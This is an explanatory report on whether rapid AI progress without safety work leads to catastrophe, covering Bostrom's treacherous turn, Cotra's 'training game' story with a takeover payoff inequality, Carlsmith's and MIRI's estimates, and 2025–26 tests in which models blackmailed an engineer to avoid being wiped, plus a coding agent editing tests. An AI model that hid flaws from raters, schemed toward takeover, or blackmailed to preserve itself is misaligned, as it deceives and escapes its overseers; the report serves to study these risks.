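# Default outcomes of rapid AI progress without safety work, and the minimum requirements for avoiding catastrophe

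## What is meant by default, safety work and catastrophe

AI safety is the study of how to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence. Much of the field is concerned with what would happen if AI systems kept growing more capable at roughly their present speed and nobody worked on making them safe. Anyone who thinks the result would be disaster then has to say what people would have to do, at a minimum, to avoid it. Writers on both questions use the word "default" for several different scenarios.

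Most writers who discuss default outcomes have in mind a situation close to the present one. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are competing to build the most capable general AI. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that these companies openly aim to build systems that outdo people at most cognitive tasks. The companies' own models do a growing share of the research behind the next models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that progress at Anthropic is running at about twice its earlier rate. In this situation, a safety team at one such company might find that its new model passes the usual tests except for one odd result that nobody can explain. The team would like three more months to look into it, but a rival plans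 to release in four weeks. The company's decision then depends on how much it cares about safety and why it cares.

### How developers train a model, and what can go wrong

A model of this kind is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input text into an output. Training adjusts these weights. In the first stage, the network predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, and after each attempt an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The resulting network continues text well but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers, until it follows instructions. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led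 to success. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to become clear.

Developers never write the model's aims into it. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher whom the research group AI Impacts interviewed in 2019, described the product of such training as a bundle of heuristics that happened to go along with high reward (AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*). If those heuristics lead the system to pursue aims, or behave in ways, that its developers did not intend, the system is misaligned. The term covers trivial cases as well as grave ones. A chatbot that flatters people because raters liked flattery is misaligned,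 and so is a coding agent that edits the tests instead of fixing the program. Shah compared training to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction. Humans remained very capable in a new environment, but they mostly want other things.

Scheming is a narrower and worse possibility, in which a misaligned system hides its aims so that it can pursue them later. Unlike the agent that edits the tests, which leaves evidence behind, a scheming system would behave well for as long as it expected someone to check. In 2019 Shah thought that almost any scenario in which misaligned AI caused human extinction would involve this kind of deception, because otherwise people would notice and switch the system off. He also thought it would be surprising if nobody caught a smaller deception first.

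How much harm a misaligned system could do depends on how capable it is, and the most serious warnings concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long pessimistic about AI, define it slightly differently, as AI that substantially surpasses humanity in every strategically important activity. An AI that excelled only at mathematics would not meet either definition.

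### Three baselines

In this report, safety work means technical, organisational or political effort intended to prevent severe harm from AI, whether or not it also improves the product. The default outcome is what would happen if some of that effort were missing, and it matters a great deal how much is missing.

A writer describing the default might assume that no one does any safety work. Or they might assume that companies do only the safety work that is profitable, enough to keep customers, satisfy insurers and avoid lawsuits. Or they might assume that today's level of effort continues, with the safety teams, outside evaluators and light regulation of 2026 still in place when far more capable systems arrive. We can learn little about the danger in one of these cases from an estimate made for another.

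A world with no safety work is the hardest starting point to make sense of, because some safety work is also product work. Training a chatbot to follow instructions, for example, gives the company something to sell. It is also a good part of safety work, since a system that does what people ask is less likely to do what they would hate. Without that training, the company would have only the raw text predictor from the first stage of training, which may well answer a question with more questions. No company would put that in charge of its research, so nobody would build a world with strictly no safety work, and it would be strange to worry about a catastrophe in it.

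A workable test for the mixed cases is whether the developer would still do the work if nobody there feared severe harm. Developers would clearly still train models to follow instructions and stop them from leaking customers' data. They mostly wouldn't check whether a model would sabotage its own overseers, at least until a customer suffered that kind of sabotage. Training models to refuse to help with biological weapons is less clear-cut, since a company might do it for its reputation alone, and a change in liability law could make this more or less likely.

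The commercial baseline also shifts as AI improves, because a firm that lets an agent work unattended for a day has more to lose from misbehaviour than one that uses a chatbot to draft emails, and will pay more for reliability. This is a reason to expect the market to supply some safety. But customers pay to fix faults they can see, and a scheming system by definition hides its faults. They also won't pay much to prevent harm to other people. Shah answered in 2019 that developers would be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. That seems a good reason to expect some caution from companies that believe the danger is real, but not from those that don't.

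The easiest baseline to picture is today's safety effort carried forward, but that could mean the same number of safety researchers or the same share of a fast-growing budget, which would differ greatly after a few years. Barnett and Scher describe a similar scenario, "Light-Touch", in which private companies go on developing AI with little government intervention. They rate its risks of loss of control and misuse as high. They also doubt that it could last, because they expect governments to step in once AI matters enough to armies and economies. If they are right, this baseline is useful for comparison but is a poor forecast.

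### Catastrophe, existential catastrophe and takeover

Estimates also cover different outcomes. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of a major war or severe pandemic, from which the survivors could rebuild. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain decisive power against the will of humanity as a whole.

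Catastrophe, existential catastrophe, AI takeover and extinction do not always occur together. If terrorists used an obedient model to design a pathogen that killed fifty million people, that would be a catastrophe, but with no AI takeover and probably no permanent loss for humanity. A dictator who used equally obedient AI to impose an unshakeable worldwide regime would cause something close to an existential catastrophe, again without an AI takeover. An AI takeover need not kill anyone, although Barnett and Scher think extinction would be the likely result. They separate loss of control from misuse, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in, and call loss of control the default outcome if superintelligence comes soon.

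Shah raised a case that is hard to classify under these definitions. People might gradually hand the economy over to AI systems, because the systems run it better, until humans have little say in anything. This could happen without any system deceiving anyone. Whether it counts as takeover depends on whether the people who agreed to every step also wanted the result. If the loss of influence is permanent, it could be an existential catastrophe either way.

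### What Shah's 90% was about

These choices matter a great deal to an estimate Shah gave in the same interview. Asya Bergal of AI Impacts asked for his credence that things go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". He said it felt like "80 to 90%, 90%, maybe", and immediately added that 90 sounded too confident.

AI Impacts summarized this as a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI will not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans", even with no additional intervention from current longtermists. Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future, and they included many of the people who worried early about AI. This claim is narrower and more exact than "things go well". AI Impacts notes in the transcript that Shah was considering only AI systems with goals of their own, so the figure excludes war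 and misuse, and things could still go very badly even if AI does not cause extinction in this way.

Shah also assumed away only one community's extra work and left everyone else's in place. His main reason for optimism was that ordinary AI researchers would notice failures while they were still small and fix them properly. His example was fairness, where a large research effort followed once people noticed that AI systems treated groups unequally. The 90% therefore applies to a level of effort somewhere between the commercial baseline and today's. It is not an estimate for a world in which nobody does safety work, and it can't show that such work is unnecessary, because it is based on the assumption that many people will do it. Even taken at face value, it leaves about a one in ten chance of extinction.

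Shah's estimate also depended on how progress unfolds. He said that if AI went from below human level to far beyond it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at something like 70%, perhaps more, though he trusted that figure even less. He was reassured because he expected progress to be gradual, with a somewhat superhuman system in use for a while before a much stronger one arrived. He stressed that gradual progress could still happen quickly in calendar time.

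Shah now leads work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, he still expected to notice problems in advance. He allowed for some risk when AI systems first become powerful enough to take over, since their good behaviour before then might not continue. His job is an awkward case for the 2019 baseline, because it is hard to say whether a company safety team under a researcher like him counts as the extra intervention or as what the industry would have done anyway.

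Barnett and Scher claim that the default trajectory has a high likelihood of catastrophe, but they assume something like today's level of safety work and count war, misuse and lock-in as well as loss of control. Their claim is therefore not simply the opposite of Shah's 90%. Some disagreement remains after accounting for these differences, mostly about whether developers will notice misalignment in time and know how to fix it.

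### How fast "rapid" is

The usual measure of speed is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It expresses what a model can do in units of human working time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the model's chance of success. If a task takes a person time *t*, the curve has the form

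P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The number *h* is the 50% time horizon: at *t* = *h* the model succeeds half the time.

METR (2026) reports that in its original data, time horizons doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is a little over threefold growth a year. Newsroom America, describing METR's plot, reports that they have lately been doubling about every four months. That is eightfold growth a year, or about 4% a week, so on this measure progress so far has been very fast but also gradual in Shah's sense. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurements to tasks that would take people far longer, and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

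A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish much sooner than people do. Nor does it mean that a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people in the comparison are more like new hires than experienced staff, because they come to each task with little context. Succeeding "half the time" is also an average, and results vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

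The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimates are especially uncertain for long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours early in the year, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Increasing the horizon by the same factor may also be harder at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes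 to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A bigger doubt is whether these results carry over to work that a computer can't mark. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. However, METR now rates the newest models as borderline above its bar on this kind of task, while a year ago models were clearly below it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The writer Ramez Naam compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure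 and 41 times longer than Google's (Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). Naam discusses several objections, including that the internal work may include impossible tasks and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead. These could shrink the gap, but they would have to account for a factor of at least 33 to close it.

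## The argument that AI trained by ordinary methods would take over

In a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) titled "Is the default outcome doom?", the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument that misaligned AI would end in disaster. He compared humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas.

The chapter relies on three claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. For instance, a system that aims to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running, keeps its goal and has more computers. Bostrom also argued that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage,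 a lead large enough to do as it liked with the world. If all three claims hold, the first superintelligence could have the power to shape the future, a goal that gives no weight to people, and a reason to take the resources people live on.

These claims are more modest than they may sound. The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that high intelligence and certain goals might still tend to go together in practice. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an outline of his reasoning from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes existential catastrophe as "a plausible default outcome" rather than a certain one.

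An obvious reply is that developers would test such a system before letting it loose. Bostrom answered that an intelligent system with bad aims would behave well in the tests, because that would get it released, and would turn on people only once they could no longer stop it. He called this the treacherous turn. If he is right, a passed test tells developers little about this particular danger. By Bayes' rule,

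odds of scheming after the test = odds before × P(pass | scheming) / P(pass | not scheming)

and if a schemer passes as reliably as an honest system, the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay where they were. Real schemers might slip up, so tests are still worth something. But a great deal depends on the odds beforehand, that is, on how likely training is to produce a schemer. Bostrom wrote before today's training methods existed and had little to say about that.

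### Cotra's account of training

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra asks what would happen if a company built very powerful AI in the most straightforward way. She assumes that the company races ahead and does not pause before its models are capable of defeating humanity. She also assumes that the training method keeps working as models and tasks get bigger, until the models can advance science on their own. Finally, she assumes a "naive safety effort", in which the company works hard on its models' everyday behaviour but takes only the most obvious steps against takeover.

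Cotra finds the assumption about the training method plausible. She adopts the other two to see what would happen without special precautions, not because she believes them. Her default is therefore close to the commercial baseline and leaves out work aimed specifically at preventing takeover. If all three assumptions hold, she thinks takeover is more likely than not.

In her story a company called Magma trains a model called Alex. Alex first learns to predict text and video, and then to imitate what people do at a computer. Magma then trains it with reinforcement learning on tasks ranging from maths puzzles to business advice. After each attempt Alex receives a reward, a number that scores how well it did. Some rewards are automatic, such as the score in a game, but many depend on a person's judgement of the result.

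By the end of training, Alex can do a scientist's desk work. Cotra argues that it would also understand its own position very well, which she calls situational awareness. It has read about machine learning, Magma wants it to do machine learning research, and it can learn from its ratings what raters like and what they miss.

The central step in the argument is that when raters make mistakes, training rewards what looks good to them over what is good. Suppose Alex writes a program with a flaw that the rater won't find. Alex will get a higher score if it doesn't mention the flaw. Cotra also imagines the Catholic Church training a model in the 1400s. If the model had worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would have scored higher by hiding this. The resulting strategy, which Cotra calls "playing the training game," is to do whatever will score best, including things the model knows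 its developers wouldn't want.

Better raters reduce the problem but don't remove it. If a model can fool its raters in a fraction *q* of cases, and gains an extra reward *g* each time, then gaming yields an average of *q* × *g* more reward than honesty. Careful raters make *q* smaller, but honesty never yields more reward than gaming, and it yields the same amount only if *q* is zero.

Magma would try the usual remedies, such as asking Alex to explain its choices, or tempting it to misbehave and then penalising it when it does. Cotra expects these to remove nearly all the faults that customers would notice. But a model that loses reward for detected lies can learn either not to lie or to lie only where detection is unlikely, and it would earn the same reward either way in the cases that Magma checks.

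At this stage the harm is small, about what a company suffers from employees who flatter the boss. It grows once Magma connects huge numbers of copies to the internet and sets them to work on research. The copies improve chips, software and themselves, and Magma's staff lose track of the details, so they can only reward crude signs of success such as rising profits. Alex now has an option that it lacked in the laboratory, which is to seize control of whatever produces its rewards. Let *p* be the chance that this works, *M* the reward from permanent control, *F* the reward after a failed attempt, and *W* the reward from continuing to work for people. An attempt then pays when

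*pM* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *W*

Magma can't raise *W* to the maximum, because training works only if better results get more reward than worse ones. As the copies grow stronger, *p* rises, and at some point the left side exceeds the right.

Alex may not care about reward as such. Like Shah, Cotra compares training to evolution, and she thinks it could easily leave Alex with a jumble of other aims. Most of those aims would also be easier to achieve if nobody could retrain Alex or shut it down. Alex might even sincerely want to help people, but it would still have had to play the training game, or training would have pushed it away from acting on that wish. Many different aims would have produced the same behaviour, and nothing in the training singles out the wish to help. If Magma caught and penalised an early takeover attempt, Alex might only learn to wait for a better chance.

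Much of this depends on what a model learns when several lessons are consistent with the same rewards. Some people have suggested to Cotra that honesty is an especially simple lesson, so training would tend to produce it even where gaming would earn slightly more reward. She doesn't find this convincing, but she says she isn't confident even in her narrow conclusion. She also deliberately simplified her scenario by having capabilities develop in one training run, when she expected them to build up over years of use.

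Training has also changed since 2022. Max Harms, who works on alignment (giving AI the aims its developers intend) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that comparatively little computing power goes into human ratings. Most goes into predicting text, learning from other AI systems' feedback, and training on tasks that can be checked automatically. This doesn't obviously make Alex safer, because a model can cheat automatic checks too. Cotra reports that many researchers who are optimistic about human feedback see a high risk of misalignment in purely automatic rewards.

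### The argument in four premises

Bostrom and Cotra differ in their details, but their arguments and most later versions share four premises:

1. Developers will build AI that is highly capable and pursues goals.
2. Ordinary training will not reliably give it the aims they intend.
3. An AI with unintended aims will have good reason to take power from people.
4. People will not be able to stop it.

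If all four are true, we should expect an AI takeover. Critics have attacked every one of them.

### Goal-directed AI

Companies want AI that gets things done, but Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that this requires the dangerous kind, which takes every effective opportunity to advance its goal. She imagines a machine made of a vast number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. With enough reflexes it could tidy a house reliably, but it would never look for strange new ways to get houses tidied, and it would have no tendency to become more single-minded. Buyers might well prefer such a machine since, as she notes, employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

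Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that such objections have answers elsewhere or disappear if one states the argument slightly differently. They count an AI as pursuing a goal if it fairly reliably brings that goal about, regardless of its internal workings. They argue that reflexes might be enough to drive a car, but an AI that solves a problem all of humanity has failed to solve must find a new method, and many of the possible methods involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. They also expect competition to make the tasks harder. For example, once one political party has an AI that wins elections through clever advertising, the other party needs an AI that can beat it.

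This seems a good answer for open-ended work such as running a company or an election campaign. It is less convincing for parts of science, since finding a new way to prove a theorem need not involve anyone's money or consent. MIRI's *The Problem*, a public statement of the institute's views, connects usefulness and danger more closely. It argues that to finish a long project when unexpected things happen, a system has to keep finding ways around obstacles, and that a person trying to switch it off is another obstacle. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans as soon as an opponent interferes but always keeps playing to win. AI companies are trying to train this persistence into their systems because an agent without it couldn't be left to work unattended for a day.

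### Unintended aims

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, argue that developers have far more control over an AI than anyone has over an animal or a person, because they can inspect and adjust every weight, choose everything the model sees in training, and repeat an experiment as often as they like. MIRI thinks this access is worth much less than it appears, because engineers who can see every weight still can't explain why a model made a given choice. Gradient descent also moves the weights towards whatever scores well, so precise control over the weights doesn't correct a mistake in the scores.

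Grace asks instead how close an AI's aims would have to be to the intended ones. People's values differ, and most people don't regard a future shaped by someone else's values as a catastrophe, so an AI's aims could be some way off without causing disaster. She adds that machine learning often gets very close. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had warned that leaving one component, such as boredom, out of a description of human values could produce a terrible future, perhaps one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace compares this to leaving the nose off a drawing of a face, a mistake that image generators, which learn from examples, almost never make.

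Jenner and Treutlein accept part of this, and a short calculation shows which part. Let *U*(*s*) be how good a state of the world *s* is for people, and *U*′(*s*) how well it satisfies the AI's aims. Suppose that the two never differ by more than *ε*. If *s*′ is the best state by the AI's standard and *s*\* the best by ours, then

*U*(*s*′) ≥ *U*′(*s*′) − *ε* ≥ *U*′(*s*\*) − *ε* ≥ *U*(*s*\*) − 2*ε*

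and people lose at most 2*ε*. So a small error everywhere is harmless. Their worry is that training makes the two agree only in simple situations that people can understand, and leaves them free to differ elsewhere. A powerful AI searches for states where *U*′ is very high, and it may find them in places that nobody ever checked. Human taste offers an example, which MIRI uses. A liking for sweet and fatty food once guided people to good nutrition, and it stopped doing so when they learned to make junk food.

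Unlike Alex, a face generator doesn't get better scores by working out what its judge will overlook. Grace allows for this difference, writing that if training produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended aims, its real aims could be almost anything.

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in a review to which Harms replied, gives a 70% chance that ordinary training will avoid catastrophic misalignment, partly because existing models are friendly. Harms disputes that they are, citing Microsoft's chatbot Sydney and OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o. He thinks the better-behaved models may look friendly only because they are too weak to do real harm. He also has a more basic objection to training on approval, which is that an AI trained this way by slaveholders would have learned to argue for slavery. These arguments show that training could instil the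 wrong aims, but not how often it would. The behaviour of real models is better evidence of how often than analogies with slaveholders or junk food.

### Reasons to take power

Most writers support the premise about power with instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for nearly any aim. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that even if this is true, it doesn't follow that AI systems would pursue power so far as to disempower humanity. Similarly, money is useful to nearly everyone, but few people rob banks to get it.

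Cotra considers the objection that few AI systems may be willing to do great harm, just as few people are psychopaths. She answers that the copies of Alex would live under the near-total control of another group, which could retrain or delete them whenever it wished. People in that position wouldn't need to be psychopaths to revolt. This is a fair reply if Alex has lasting aims that retraining would frustrate, but the argument has to establish that Alex would have such aims.

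Grace's objection about time is harder to answer. A system gains from taking over the world only if it cares about the fairly distant future. A chess player who cares only about winning the current timed game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to become a better player. People plan years ahead but rarely a century ahead, so companies may have little reason to train AI to plan that far. The objection somewhat weakens Cotra's own story, in which training rewards Alex only for what happens before the end of the current task. If Alex cared only about that period, it would gain little from permanent control. However, longer tasks would weaken this protection, and Cotra expects Magma to train Alex for long-range planning.

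Even an AI that wanted more power might get it peacefully. The researcher Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher) has argued that AI systems with aims of their own might find it better to trade and compromise with people than to fight them. The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage supports this up to a point. Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 100 chips or inspect 100 machines, while a person can design one chip or inspect ten machines. The AI is better at both, but it gives up one chip design for each inspection it does, while the person gives up only a tenth of one. Both therefore gain if the AI designs one chip for the person in exchange for every two inspections.

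MIRI replies that the law breaks down when one side has more to gain from overpowering the other than from trading. People didn't keep trading with horses after they invented the car. In the example, the AI might do better by taking the land and electricity that support the person and using them to run another copy of itself, which could inspect ten times as many machines. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how much a fight would harm the AI. Countries with conflicting goals mostly avoid destroying each other, but a war between them usually does both sides a lot of harm. An AI would have less reason to hold back if people could do it little harm.

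### Could people stop it?

Grace thinks introductions to AI risk often misread human history when they argue that people dominate other animals because they are cleverer, so something cleverer still would dominate people. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from what societies have learned and built up over time. Even with John von Neumann, a scientist of legendary intelligence, the Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people and several years to build an atomic bomb. Similarly, a single AI somewhat smarter than any person would not invent new superweapons by itself, nor would it grow rich if its owners kept what it earned.

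A developer can run many copies of one model, though, and the copies could be much smarter than humans. MIRI suggests imagining a superintelligence as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who work round the clock at ten thousand times human speed. At that rate, they would do nearly two hundred years of thinking in a week. MIRI grants that their technology wouldn't advance ten thousand times as fast, because some experiments can't be sped up.

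Jenner and Treutlein think it matters little whether the first superhuman AI could take over, because developers will keep building stronger ones until some AI can. Their argument would hold if nothing else changed, but people will also get better at controlling AI and may use some AI systems to guard against others. A soldier with a machine gun could have beaten a large group of medieval knights, but no soldier today can seize a country alone, because other people have machine guns too. A coup requires many people who trust one another. Similarly, the risk of an AI takeover depends heavily on whether AI systems would cooperate against humans, which might be easier for copies of one model with the same aims than for a group of plotting officers.

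Carlsmith thinks people might well contain many failures before any became disastrous. AI systems might steal money or seize infrastructure, and each incident could lead to product recalls, new laws and stricter standards, much as nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power. He says this could go wrong if careful companies fell behind careless ones, if a misaligned system behaved well for a long time after its release, or if capabilities grew too fast for anyone to learn from the accidents.

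### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith also estimated the probability that advanced AI would seek power in unintended ways and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The AI he considered outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. It also makes and carries out plans, and understands what it could gain from power over people. He based his estimate on six premises, assigning each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

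| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building a version that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
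| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures reduce the total most. Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to make an AI that was safe in every conceivable situation, but he was much less sure it would be hard to make one that was safe in the situations it would actually meet. He also expected ordinary tests to reveal many problems unless the AI was successfully deceiving its developers. He thought the world might still respond well enough to stop the damage from growing after a trillion-dollar loss, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

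He treated the result, about 5%, as very unstable. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low or high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that it had risen to more than 10%. Some increase follows from the passage of time alone, because companies now compete to build AI agents. A reader who regards the possibility and the incentives as settled can leave out the 65% and 80% assigned to them. The other four figures multiply to about 10%, so the estimate roughly doubles even if the reader's view of alignment stays the same.

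Yudkowsky has long criticised this way of reasoning, which he calls the multiple stage fallacy. Harms brings the charge against Bentham's Bulldog, who listed five ways in which humanity might escape. The blogger gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds such AI, 70% that ordinary training makes it safe enough, 70% that better methods work if ordinary training doesn't, 60% that people shut it down after a near miss, and 20% that it couldn't defeat humanity anyway. The chance that all five fail is

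0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

Harms finds three faults in this method. People don't adjust each probability enough for what the earlier stages imply. For example, if every alignment method has failed, developers may well have been careless or the AI deceptive, and either would make a timely shutdown less likely than it seemed at the start. People also forget other routes to the same disaster, such as a gradual loss of influence or one hostile AI among many friendly ones. And they tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. The method can also exaggerate danger. If someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years because 99% sounds reasonable, the chance of extinction over the century comes out at 63%.

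Bentham's Bulldog answered that the estimates already took the earlier stages into account, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting how many things must all go wrong. Carlsmith had anticipated the problem. He called his figure a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and he tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. It also came to about 5%, though he doubted that this did much to remove any bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Multiplying six probabilities doesn't have to give a low result, since six premises at 95% each would give 74%. Carlsmith's figure is low mainly because he thought that developers had a fair chance of making AI safe enough, and that people had a fair chance of recovering if they didn't.

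### MIRI's near-certainty

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. It assumes that companies will continue to do some safety work but expects that work to fail. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, make this case for general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) analysed the book with a method engineers use to argue that a dangerous system is safe. In their reading, the book's argument depends on four claims: superintelligence is within reach of current techniques, the resulting system's aims don't protect human survival, the system can overpower human oversight, and the first lethal failure is final and comes without usable warning. For all four to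 be 90% likely together, each has to be about 97% likely on average, given the ones before it.

MIRI is so confident partly because it sees many ways for AI to cause disaster and few ways to prevent it. It thinks most of the goals an AI might end up with are incompatible with human survival, and that a superintelligence could prepare several takeover plans at once, of which only one would need to work. Developers' methods would have to work the first time an AI is strong enough to take over, which MIRI calls the first critical try, even though developers can test those methods only on weaker AI.

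That difference doesn't by itself show that the methods would fail. Engineers often test a machine in one place and use it in another, which works if the two places are alike in the ways that matter. Testing and use would not be alike for a scheming AI, because it would behave well until it could take over. If the AI isn't scheming, experience with weaker systems may carry over quite well. MIRI's case is therefore much stronger for someone who already accepts something like Cotra's account of training.

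MIRI also does not expect AI to solve the problem for us. It cites its 2024 paper *Misalignment and Catastrophe*, by Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett, on the hazards of using unaligned AI for work as complex as alignment research. If such research requires an AI to pursue difficult goals flexibly over a long time, an AI that can do it may already be dangerous.

Harms concedes that a non-expert would be mistaken to become as pessimistic as the book's authors just from reading their short book. He says the book's thesis is about what would happen if someone built superintelligence, not about how sure readers should be. He attributes the authors' pessimism, and his own, to many years of looking hard for solutions without finding any. The 90% figure therefore depends partly on experience that an outsider can't easily check.

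Barrett and colleagues found much firmer evidence for some parts of the case than for others. Published measurements support the claim that capability has grown with computing power and data, though the trend may not continue to superintelligence. Because no superintelligence exists yet, much of the remaining evidence is theory and analogy, and they suspect that not every serious objection would be easy to dismiss. They also separate the book's main claim from its proposal, an international treaty against developing superintelligence. The proposal requires two more claims, which the book argues for far less fully, that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and that governments must enact it now. The book also doesn't address other training methods that might produce safer AI, or the catastrophes that people could cause with AI well short of superintelligence.

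## What tests and incidents show about current models

The case for expecting an AI takeover depends heavily on the premise that ordinary training will not reliably give AI the aims its developers intend. Researchers can now study models that work alone for hours, whereas Bostrom had no such models and Cotra had only much weaker ones. In 2026, some of the newer models attacked real systems outside the tests they were taking.

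Nearly any lapse shows that a model sometimes does what its developers didn't intend, and few people dispute that current models are misaligned in this sense. The takeover argument depends on a stronger claim, that a model has an aim that lasts beyond the task at hand and that it would hide if necessary. Cheating on an exercise to pass it is only weak evidence of such an aim. Sabotaging many unrelated tasks in ways that all served one outside purpose would be much stronger evidence.

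Good behaviour on tests is also hard to interpret. A high score means little if the developers trained the model on close copies of the test, or if the model can detect that it is being tested. Improved behaviour in situations very different from those used in training is stronger evidence, because the model has then probably learned something general.

### Training that carries over to new situations

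In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with access to a company's email reads that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude 4, tried to blackmail him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of older Claude models and to find out which kinds of training also improved behaviour in other situations.

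Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over test scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Researchers first trained it on about 10,000 generated conversations that closely copied the test, in which an AI faces a similar temptation and resists it. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers in which the AI still resisted but also explained its reasons, and training on these lowered the rate to about 3%. Using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

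The team got the same result by training on conversations in which a person faces the dilemma and asks the AI for advice. This took 3 million tokens (fragments of words), about one twenty-eighth as much data, even though the AI in these examples never has to act. The resulting model also did best on a separate automated audit for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic did train Claude Sonnet 4.5 on copies of the test, and that model hardly ever resorts to blackmail there, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaves far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

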